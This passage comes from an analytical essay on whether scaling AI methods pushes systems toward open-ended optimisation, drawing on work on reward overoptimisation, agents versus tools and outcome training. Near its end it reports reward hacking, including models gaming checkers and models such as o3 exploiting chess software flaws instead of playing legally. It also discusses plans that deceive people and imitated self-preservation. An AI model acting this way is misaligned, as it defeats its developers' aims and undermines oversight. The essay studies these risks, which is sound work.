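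The word "harness" also covers several kinds of structure. The researchers found that letting the model open files and run code helped a great deal, while having people decide how to search or divide the work helped little. A strong model may therefore need very little instruction about method and still depend heavily on its tools. If Shah's account is right, each kind of structure probably has its own threshold.

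### Driving systems

Driving is a harder test of both designs because a mistake can kill someone. A modular system has separate components that detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. Engineers can test each component and often tell which one caused an error. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor readings into a path or driving commands. Training can then improve detection where it matters for driving, whereas training a detector separately may penalize a missed bin as much as a missed child.

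Companies have increasingly mixed the two. Tesla moved to end-to-end networks for city driving in 2024, replacing most of the hand-written code that had controlled the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a combined design in late 2025. It trains the parts of its driving model together, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. This design fits Drexler's claim that components can be distinct and still deeply integrated.

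The two companies' results can't settle which training method is better. Waymo uses laser sensors and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. The companies have also operated under different levels of human supervision. A fair comparison would keep the sensors, roads and supervision the same. A company may also keep some structure for safety, as Waymo does with its checks, even when a trained network drives well without it.

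Driving also illustrates Drexler's distinction between learning and doing a task. He describes a company that collects experience from many cars, trains new software centrally and tests it before sending it out. A thousand cars gather a thousand hours of experience in one hour. Each car can therefore benefit from the whole fleet's experience without pursuing any goal beyond its current journey, and this remains true if one network replaces the car's separate modules.

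### What a unified system would show about goals

Generality, the range of tasks a system can perform, is different from goal-directedness. An ideal translator would be very general in its knowledge but would have no goal beyond translating the text it receives. Making it a single network instead of a set of modules would not give it other goals.

Drexler's report also describes a system with a much simpler aim and far more dangerous behaviour. A developer gives a program trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet and rewards it for moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The program might bet that a company's shares will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make them fall. The danger comes from an objective with no upper limit and from the actions the developer has allowed, so the program doesn't need to be able to write poetry or prove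 theorems to be dangerous.

Ngo gives another reason to expect a general system to have open-ended goals, which is that people, the only example of general intelligence we have, pursue such goals. People learned, both as a species and as individuals, by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. Many researchers expected to reach general AI similarly, by training agents in simulated worlds. Ngo doubted that such agents would remain bounded even if people used them as services. Slate Star Codex also raises the possibility that this kind of training might produce agents more easily than services.

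This argument links generality to goals, but the link depends on a particular kind of training. Evolution favoured creatures that survived and reproduced over long periods, while developers can reward a system for finishing one task quickly. Language models have also acquired much of their breadth by predicting text, without first acting in a simulated world. A unified system produced by long, unconstrained interaction would be more concerning than an equally broad one that learned mainly from text.

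Keeping services separate doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour either. Shah gave the example of one service that plans for an hour and another that carries out the next step of the plan. Both have limited jobs. But Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked what would stop the planner from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving people or even killing everyone. Shah agreed that the plan could contain such steps even though neither service had a long-term goal. He thought the problem would be easier to address in this form because people could inspect the plan before the second service acted on it. That protection lasts only as long as people are willing to wait for the inspection, and Ngo expects businesses to face pressure to remove people from the process once their involvement no longer improves the results.

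## Why more compute can mean harder optimisation of an objective

Deep Blue used a hand-written formula to estimate who was winning, and the formula also steered it towards positions its builders approved of, such as those with a well-sheltered king. AlphaZero's designers removed that guidance and trained the program only on the results of its games. If general methods do push AI towards open-ended optimisation, this change is the most likely reason.

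### From a written score to the final result

Suppose a player can give up a bishop for an attack that wins twenty moves later. A program like Deep Blue may not search far enough to find the win. It then relies on its formula, which subtracts the value of a bishop and adds whatever its builders thought an attack was worth, so it may reject the move. In AlphaZero's training, a win counts the same whether or not the winner lost a bishop, so the sacrifice counts against a position only if it tends to lead to draws or losses.

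Hand-written criteria like these restrict the means a system uses, even if developers meant them only as hints about winning. Once developers remove them, the final objective becomes the main constraint. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores how the system reached them. A designer can use such an objective to reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the machine is then free to use methods she would have ruled out if she had thought of them.

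In chess this freedom is harmless, because the rules allow only legal moves and AlphaZero can affect only the board. Winning is also exactly what the designers wanted, whereas Deep Blue's formula only estimated it, so training on the result brought the program closer to its designers' aim. Few other tasks have a score that matches the aim so exactly. A developer who wants helpful answers has to use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for helpfulness, and the effect of more compute depends on how well the proxy continues to track helpfulness as the system is optimised harder.

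### Choosing the best of many outputs

*Best-of-n* selection is one of the simplest ways to use compute to optimise an objective. A language model writes *n* responses to the same request, a second network called a *reward model* scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which a person has chosen the better of two responses. More compute allows a larger *n*, much as it allows a chess program to search deeper.

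Suppose the reward model ranks a response above a fraction *u* of what the language model usually writes. Selection makes that response n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With *n* = 4, the very best response becomes four times as likely, and a middling one, with *u* = 0.5, becomes half as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio, taken over the responses that selection keeps, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

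log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is zero when *n* is 1. It grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of *n*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) play the part of the human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these as proxies, and checked the selected responses against the large model. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the divergence and the average unselected response scores zero, the true score was close to

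d(a − b × d)

Here *a* reflects how much mild selection helps, and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it held.

With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Responses (*n*) | Divergence | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
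| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.51 |

The true score peaks where *d* equals a/(2b), which here means 43 responses. Writing nearly a hundred times as many loses more than a third of the gain. At about 180,000 responses, the true score is back to zero, which is no better than taking the model's first response.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s.

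Random error in the proxy doesn't have to cause a fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point better in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but stronger selection still helps. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

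More compute did not always make the results worse in these experiments. With a larger reward model, *b* was smaller and the true score peaked higher. The experiments compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from selection because it wrote better responses to begin with, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. The harm came from optimising ever harder against a fixed reward model. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the second *d* in the formula.

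### What later work has confirmed and revised

The 2022 models were small by current standards, and the experiment used another network as the "truth". Later work has confirmed that heavy selection can lower true quality, but has also shown that this is avoidable.

The effect also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The ground truth in this work was GPT-4's judgements.

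*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true score either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses direction exactly once. One test used a proxy that was perfect except in the top 5 per cent of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. The response with the highest proxy score comes from that top 5 per cent about 19 per cent of the time with *n* = 4, and about 92 per cent of the time with *n* = 50. Heavier selection can therefore make a previously minor flaw decide the result.

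Developers can limit the damage by choosing *n* well or by changing how they select responses. Khalaf and colleagues give a way to find the best *n* if someone can score a sample of responses for true quality. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as *n* grew. Their method penalises responses that the original model would rarely write, and its accuracy didn't fall.

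*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures how often the selected response would beat an ordinary one, instead of its average quality. By this measure, no method does better than best-of-n with a well-chosen *n*, but too large an *n* can still do harm. The paper gives a variant that provably avoids this. The proofs in both papers assume that the reward model judges ordinary responses fairly accurately, so these methods can't make up for a bad proxy.

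Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons made the proxy more robust, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. Where data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent.

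This limits how far the bitter lesson applies beyond games. AlphaZero could use more compute to play more games, each of which gave a new and correct result. Selecting harder against a model of human preferences provides no new information about those preferences. Beyond some point, extra selection is useless or harmful unless developers add more human judgements or another source of feedback.

### A limit on optimisation

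Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training doesn't produce a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the model, the data and the computing are all finite.
2. The objective is itself an imperfect version of what the developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down completely.
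3. Under strong optimisation, gaps like these can make further optimisation harmful.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin.
5. So developers should limit optimisation before they get there.

The claim about strong optimisation draws on mathematical work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others. The effect of strong optimisation depends on whether outputs of outstanding quality are more common at the extreme than outputs that the proxy greatly overrates. If they are, a very high score still indicates high quality, and optimisation stays useful. If greatly overrated outputs are more common, the highest scores come mostly from the proxy's errors, and optimisation becomes useless or lowers true quality, in some cases without limit.

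The method of optimisation matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n selection avoids the most severe failures if extreme scores become rare quickly enough. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection under the same condition, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are so complex that a proxy can go wrong in many ways, but they don't prove that general-purpose AI falls into it. Their claim that nobody can locate the danger in advance matters less where mistakes do little harm, since developers can check true quality as they go and stop when it starts to fall. It matters much more where nobody can measure true quality, or where the first serious failure would be irreversible.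 But in those cases it is also hard to know how far to limit optimisation. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but they give no way to calculate how much of either would be enough.

They expect the failure to end in a loss of human control only for systems that act with growing autonomy, and a poor proxy doesn't make a system more autonomous.

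### Harder and more open-ended optimisation

*Harder* optimisation means finding higher-scoring results for the same objective with the same actions available, while more *open-ended* optimisation means looser limits on means, time or reach. A developer who raises *n* from 4 to 4,096 in best-of-*n* sampling makes the system optimise its proxy much harder, but the system still returns only one piece of text. More compute produces harder optimisation, but people decide whether to make it more open-ended by giving the system a bank account, letting it run for a month, or asking it to raise profits instead of answering a question.

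| | Few actions, short task | Many actions, long task |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak optimisation** | A chess program that looks two moves ahead | A robot controlled by an untrained network |
| **Strong optimisation** | AlphaZero | A superhuman agent that maintains the software of an energy grid |

The robot and the energy grid are examples from Marklund and colleagues. Their argument for catastrophe requires both strong optimisation and a complex environment. They model an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective and knows its environment well enough to find the highest-scoring plan. They prove that, under certain conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about her preferences to make the agent safe.

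Under the same conditions, incompetent behaviour is safe. The untrained robot falls over and stays there. A coding agent that made random changes to the grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities to the right degree both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. Similarly, the true score in best-of-n selection can peak at a moderate *n*.

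The proof assumes that an agent pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill would leave things far worse than an agent acting at random. This is plausible for an agent that can rearrange a country's energy supply, but it doesn't apply to a chess program, which can do nothing worse than lose the game. The proof also concerns an agent that finds the best plan for its objective, which real systems rarely do outside small problems.

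Harder optimisation can also reveal that a system had more actions available than its designers realised. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software running the game once they inferred that they couldn't win legally. AlphaZero had the same objective but could only choose among legal moves. A weaker language model with the same access to the software might never have found the flaws. Harder optimisation is therefore easy to distinguish from more open-ended optimisation when something enforces the limits on a system's actions, as the rules do in AlphaZero's games, but harder to distinguish when the designers have only assumed those limits.

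### Gwern's argument that people will choose agents

More compute can change which uses of a system are worth paying for, though it doesn't determine how people use it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues on both economic and technical grounds that agents will displace tools of Karnofsky's kind, which leave the action to a person.

The economic half uses *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. As machines get faster, removing the human check speeds up the whole process by a larger factor. Suppose a machine takes an hour to recommend a decision and a person takes an hour to check it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later machine needs only 36 seconds, the process still takes just over an hour with the person, so removing her now makes it about a hundred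 times faster.

Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including stray mouse clicks. In another example, YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for a recommendation's later effects. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

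These examples make it likely that people will drop the approval step where speed matters and mistakes do little damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop this. The trading firm Knight Capital, another of Gwern's examples, suffered heavy losses from a fault in its automated trading. Firms that bear such losses have a reason to keep some limits, though less reason to care about harm to other people.

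The economic half gives weaker support to the prediction that agents will become open-ended. A chess program that plays without a human partner can still make only legal moves. A passenger wants a driverless car to drive, but not to use every possible means of arriving sooner. YouTube's change went further, because the new system optimised for more than the next video and could gradually change what people watched. Gwern points out that investors would rather have a machine that makes money than one that gives advice, and making money is an objective with no natural upper limit. Handing work back to a person between short tasks also takes time, so businesses have some reason to assign longer ones. There is therefore real pressure to use agents more broadly, but people can broaden their use in some respects without doing so in others.

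The technical half of the argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. But this doesn't show which a developer can build with a given budget, because the agent also has to learn when acting helps. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and concedes that agents may need much more compute. Gwern thinks the advantage of agents will probably grow with better hardware, more data and harder tasks. This resembles Sutton's reasoning, applied to a system's choices instead of its knowledge.

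Much of the evidence is about how systems learn. Suppose a program has to find where doses become unsafe on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and each test shows whether one dose is safe. If it tests doses at random, it needs something like a thousand tests to find the boundary to within about one unit, but if it chooses each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. Gwern makes a similar point about robots. A collection of random arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn to grip, while one that tries movements and builds on its best attempts can make progress. AlphaGo also went from professional to superhuman strength when it moved from predicting human moves to exploring through self-play.

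Gwern counts as actions a network's choices about which part of an image to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and what to do in the outside world. A tool could make all but the last of these choices and still leave its recommendation for a person to approve. AlphaGo, for example, explored only a simulated board. The technical half of Gwern's argument is therefore strong evidence that systems will control more of their own computation and learning, but much weaker evidence that they need broad powers to act in the outside world.

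Some external actions clearly help, such as opening files and running code in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments. External action also becomes more necessary when the useful data don't exist yet. For example, a program that chooses which molecule to test next needs either a person to run each test or permission to run the laboratory itself.

Gwern also questions whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, is really a tool. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tries out different versions of the service and keeps those that people use more. The program might then only display routes, while Google's process of revising it would optimise usage through its effects on many drivers. A rule that the program may only display routes would not restrain that process.

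## Language models trained by prediction and then on outcomes

AlphaZero learned to raise a score, as did most of the agents in Gwern's examples. Language models, the general method that has spread furthest since, got most of their early ability by learning to predict text that people had already written, which doesn't require a network to cause any outcome. Since about 2024, developers have added a large second stage of training that scores results. Language models are therefore a good test of whether scaling up a general method pushes AI towards open-ended optimisation.

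### Learning by prediction

A program first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. For a text of *N* tokens, training tries to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

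One of Watson's source texts contained the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." If a network assigns "Nixon" a probability of 0.01 after the first two words, that token adds about 4.6 to the summed loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.9 only 0.11. The update changes the network's weights slightly to make "Nixon" a little more probable after those words.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If a phrase continues one way 70 per cent of the time and another way 30 per cent of the time, the network does best by forecasting exactly 0.7 and 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the average to 1.39. A program that earned a point for each correct guess should instead always guess the more common continuation, which is right 70 per cent of the time, because guessing in proportion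 is right only 58 per cent of the time. Prediction training therefore reproduces the variety in what people write, while training to maximise a reward concentrates the output on whatever scores best.

The text is also fixed before training begins. A chess program can gain by steering the game because its moves change the next position, but a forecast about Nixon can't change the next word of an old news report. A network that preferred some state of the world therefore wouldn't lower its loss by trying to bring it about, and the training doesn't select for such a preference. This doesn't prove that no such preference could arise, because the loss measures only how good the forecasts are, not how the network makes them.

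Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the way language models learn from prediction has no close parallel in people. When the next letter in the data is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a", so an observation turns directly into behaviour. People copy others only when they want to. For example, someone who sees a person he despises take up skateboarding becomes less likely to try it himself.

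The people a network copies do have goals, though. If a network continues a story about a manager who learns that her customers have become more sensitive to price, it will probably have her cut the price, because most human writers would. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adjustment as evidence of a goal, but here the goal belongs to a character. If a developer uses the text to set a real shop's prices, customers will see the same price cut whether the goal is the network's or the character's.

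### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that most of a language model's ability comes from the goal-less stage of prediction training. At the time, this stage used more than 99.9 per cent of the computing that went into a chatbot. Barak compared the resulting model to a forklift, which supplies strength but needs a driver. The driver can be a written prompt or an *adaptor*, a small amount of further training that directs the model towards a task.

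Barak agrees with Gwern that agents are more useful than tools, but he doubts that they will be more intelligent. He thinks prediction on existing data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing into intelligence. He is hopeful about safety because people would mainly need to align the adaptor, which can be far smaller than the model and easier to study. Someone could still attach a malicious adaptor, but the resulting agent would not automatically be more intelligent than its opponents, who could use the same model.

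Some rough guesses by Byrnes illustrate how much prediction might contribute. He imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof at each stage of its training:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 1 in 10^50 |
| After prediction training | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on checked results | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, prediction training accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. But a mathematician who wants a proof would get most of the practical benefit from the later stages, which raise the success rate from one in a thousand to three in ten.

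Barak's division between ability and direction describes the models of 2023 well. It is less reassuring about complete systems, because a model is just as capable when its user is reckless, and a small adaptor takes little computing to make. The division also becomes less clear if developers put much more computing into the later training, which changes the model itself.

### A general learner designed without agency

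Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, is less willing to treat ordinary prediction as safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues warn that a model trained to complete human text may also imitate human goals, including self-preservation. Even ordinary human failings could become dangerous in a model with superhuman abilities and many copies running in parallel.

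*Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain its data instead of imitating the people who produced it. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could account for the observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. If a company claims in a report that its drug is safe, a model trained to imitate learns to write similar claims. Scientist AI should estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and how likely the company would be to make it if it were false.

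Bengio and colleagues accept that agency could still emerge in such a system. To prevent this, they suggest using a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world and restricting the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen in an imagined situation. These measures partly answer Yudkowsky's worry that a machine might choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. If training scores an explanation only on how well it accounts for the data, a false explanation does not score higher for being persuasive.

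Scientist AI could also help with research without running experiments itself. In the earlier example of finding an unsafe dose, choosing the tests well saved most of the work. A system that only estimates probabilities could work out which dose would be most informative to test and leave the testing to a person. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions can guide experiments in this way without reinforcement learning.

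Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and a rule would block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues list other ways to limit agents, including giving them only specialised knowledge, fewer actions and a short planning horizon. These match three of the four things a designer fixes.

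The Scientist AI proposal is compatible with the bitter lesson, since the system would learn its theories with deep networks and could use more computing to improve them. It shows that a general learner need not be designed to pursue goals. But it is a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that such a system can keep up with agents. Bengio and colleagues say that the leading companies are increasingly building agents.

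### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton thinks language models lack something essential. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that they do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a substantive goal because it "doesn't change the world". He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while a reinforcement learning system learns what works. He also thinks a language model has no way to determine during normal use whether its output was right.

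Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he regards mathematics as closer to pure computation, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

Part of this dispute is about the definition of intelligence. Sutton follows John McCarthy in defining it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a pure predictor isn't intelligent, however well it writes programs. The definition leaves open whether people will find predictors good enough for most work.

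Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge, and they improve as people add more of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a knowledge-based approach that loses. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton said nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

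Learning from results replaced human knowledge in chess, but in language, prediction of human text replaced hand-written rules. Sutton regards such prediction as having no goal. If he is right, the evidence for the bitter lesson does not yet fully favour goal-seeking systems. He predicts that goal-seeking learners will win next, but he also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

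### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton give the fullest version of that forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Imitation also can't supply theorems or inventions that nobody has produced yet. An agent that learns from its own experience gets better data as it becomes more capable.

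"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, as its main recent example. AlphaProof was first trained on about a hundred thousand proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a system that checks each step of a proof, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The agents that Silver and Sutton want to build differ from ordinary chatbots in all four of the things that a designer fixes:

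| | Chatbots trained on human data | Silver and Sutton's agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Mostly human writing | Mostly the agent's own experience |
| **Objective** | Matching text, or pleasing a person who judges the answer | Measured results, such as exam marks or carbon dioxide levels |
| **Actions** | Writing to a user | Operating software, instruments and robots |
| **Time span** | One short exchange | Months or years |

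If progress needs new data and the data come from acting, developers have a reason to let agents take more actions. If the important results take months to appear, they also have a reason to let agents act over longer periods. This is probably the best argument that scaling general methods leads to open-ended optimisation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

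AlphaProof supports only part of this argument. It got all of its experience from a proof checker and could only write mathematics. An agent with an accurate simulator that takes little compute can learn from a great deal of experience without any power over the outside world. The argument is more convincing for medicine, where nobody can simulate a whole patient.

Silver and Sutton also propose that an agent's reward should be able to change. If a user asks to become fitter, a second network would choose a reward from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and would change it if the user became unhappy with the results. An agent told to make paperclips would receive a different reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. This could correct many rewards that are poor proxies for what people want, if people notice the problem and the agent doesn't interfere with their complaints.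 Silver and Sutton don't guarantee this, but they point out that real experiments take time, which may limit how fast such systems improve.

### How outcome training works

Developers have combined the two approaches by starting with a model that predicts text and then rewarding it for results. Outcome training is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. A common version works like this:

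1. The program gives the model a task, and the model makes several attempts. Each attempt may include thousands of tokens of written reasoning, and sometimes the use of tools such as a web browser.
2. An automatic checker looks at the result of each attempt and gives it a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for the group from each attempt's reward.
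4. An update makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The updated model tries the next task.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why models are usually trained by prediction first. With a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a thousand attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but at the odds Byrnes imagines for a random network, the program would never find one.

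The checker in this example evaluates only the result, so the objective is consequentialist in Marklund and colleagues' sense. In prediction training, people specify the method by example, because every token has to match what a person wrote. Outcome training leaves the method unspecified, and a successful attempt raises the probability of all its steps, whether they were sensible, wasteful or dishonest.

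People still design the tasks, however. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, were growing quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this industry to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules. Companies now pay specialists to write questions and examples.

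Patel argues that a model able to learn on the job wouldn't need to practice on each piece of software beforehand. If so, more general methods will probably replace outcome training in its current form too, in line with the bitter lesson. A commenter on his essay suggested that a large enough variety of tasks might teach a general ability to act, much as a large variety of text taught common sense. That would make the training less like expert systems and give the second claim more support, because the ability to pursue a result would no longer depend on preparation for a particular job.

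### How much computing goes into outcomes

Barak's figure of 99.9 per cent no longer holds for some models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the cost of prediction training for its V3.2 model in 2025. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for prediction. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used more computing to post-train its coding model than was used in the original prediction training.

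These are the companies' own figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. Post-training can include methods other than outcome training. Most leading developers keep the details secret, so we have no sound estimate for the whole industry. The share of computing can also exaggerate how much the model changes, because outcome training uses much of its computing to generate attempts and, as Byrnes understands it, makes relatively few updates.

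The quality of the predictor still matters. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning when it first reduced the model's prediction loss. This fits Barak's view that prediction supplies much of a model's ability, but it also means developers don't have to choose between a good predictor and an agent.

### Ord's argument that outcome training scales poorly

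Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that developers would soon find further outcome training too expensive. His evidence came mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show the model's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Using a hundred times as much computing to answer the questions raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using a hundred times as much for outcome training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

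On these charts, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking time does to produce the same gain, so matching the benefit of 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more training. Ord combined this with estimates of how prediction training compares with thinking time, and concluded that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

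Part of the reason is that training on outcomes provides less feedback. A model that predicts 10,000 tokens of text can learn something from each of them. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then receives a pass or a fail gets at most one bit of information from the checker. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as prediction does.

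Increasing outcome training was still good value at first, because developers had been spending so little on it. Raising its cost from 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of prediction training makes the whole model only about 9 per cent more expensive to train. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in outcome training makes the model 5.5 times as expensive. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a companion essay by Ord, contrasts this with the years up to 2023, when OpenAI increased prediction training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

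Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra thinking time often gives a better return than extra reinforcement learning, but it makes two replies to Ord. First, he read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better methods can make the slope steeper. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Second, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On the faster estimate, work that costs $50,000 with the first capable model might cost $5,000 a year later.

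Later experiments haven't settled how the curve continues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate after an amount of computing *C* with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *R₀* is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If the starting rate is 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and *B* is 1, the model reaches 40 per cent at *C_mid*. It reaches about 56 per cent with ten times as much compute, and only just under 60 per cent with a hundred times as much.

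*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a similar S-shaped curve with a formula in which every tenfold increase adds the same amount. For a 14-billion-parameter model, both fitted the observed results well. In the example above, the second formula would add another 16 points for the next tenfold increase, predicting about 73 per cent instead of 60. Two formulas can therefore fit the available data well and still lead to very different conclusions about whether it is worth paying for more.

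If Ord is right, cost will limit how far developers can use outcome training to shape models. That would weaken the claim that more computing keeps pushing AI to pursue results harder. But a modest amount of outcome training can change what a model does with abilities it already has. Epoch AI and Ord agree that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning and action. So even inefficient outcome training lets a model usefully pursue a result for longer.

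### Evidence of wider means

Developers who score only a model's results see *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well by a method that defeats the purpose of the score. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this as a top concern. They said that models find ways to game the checkers and that preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

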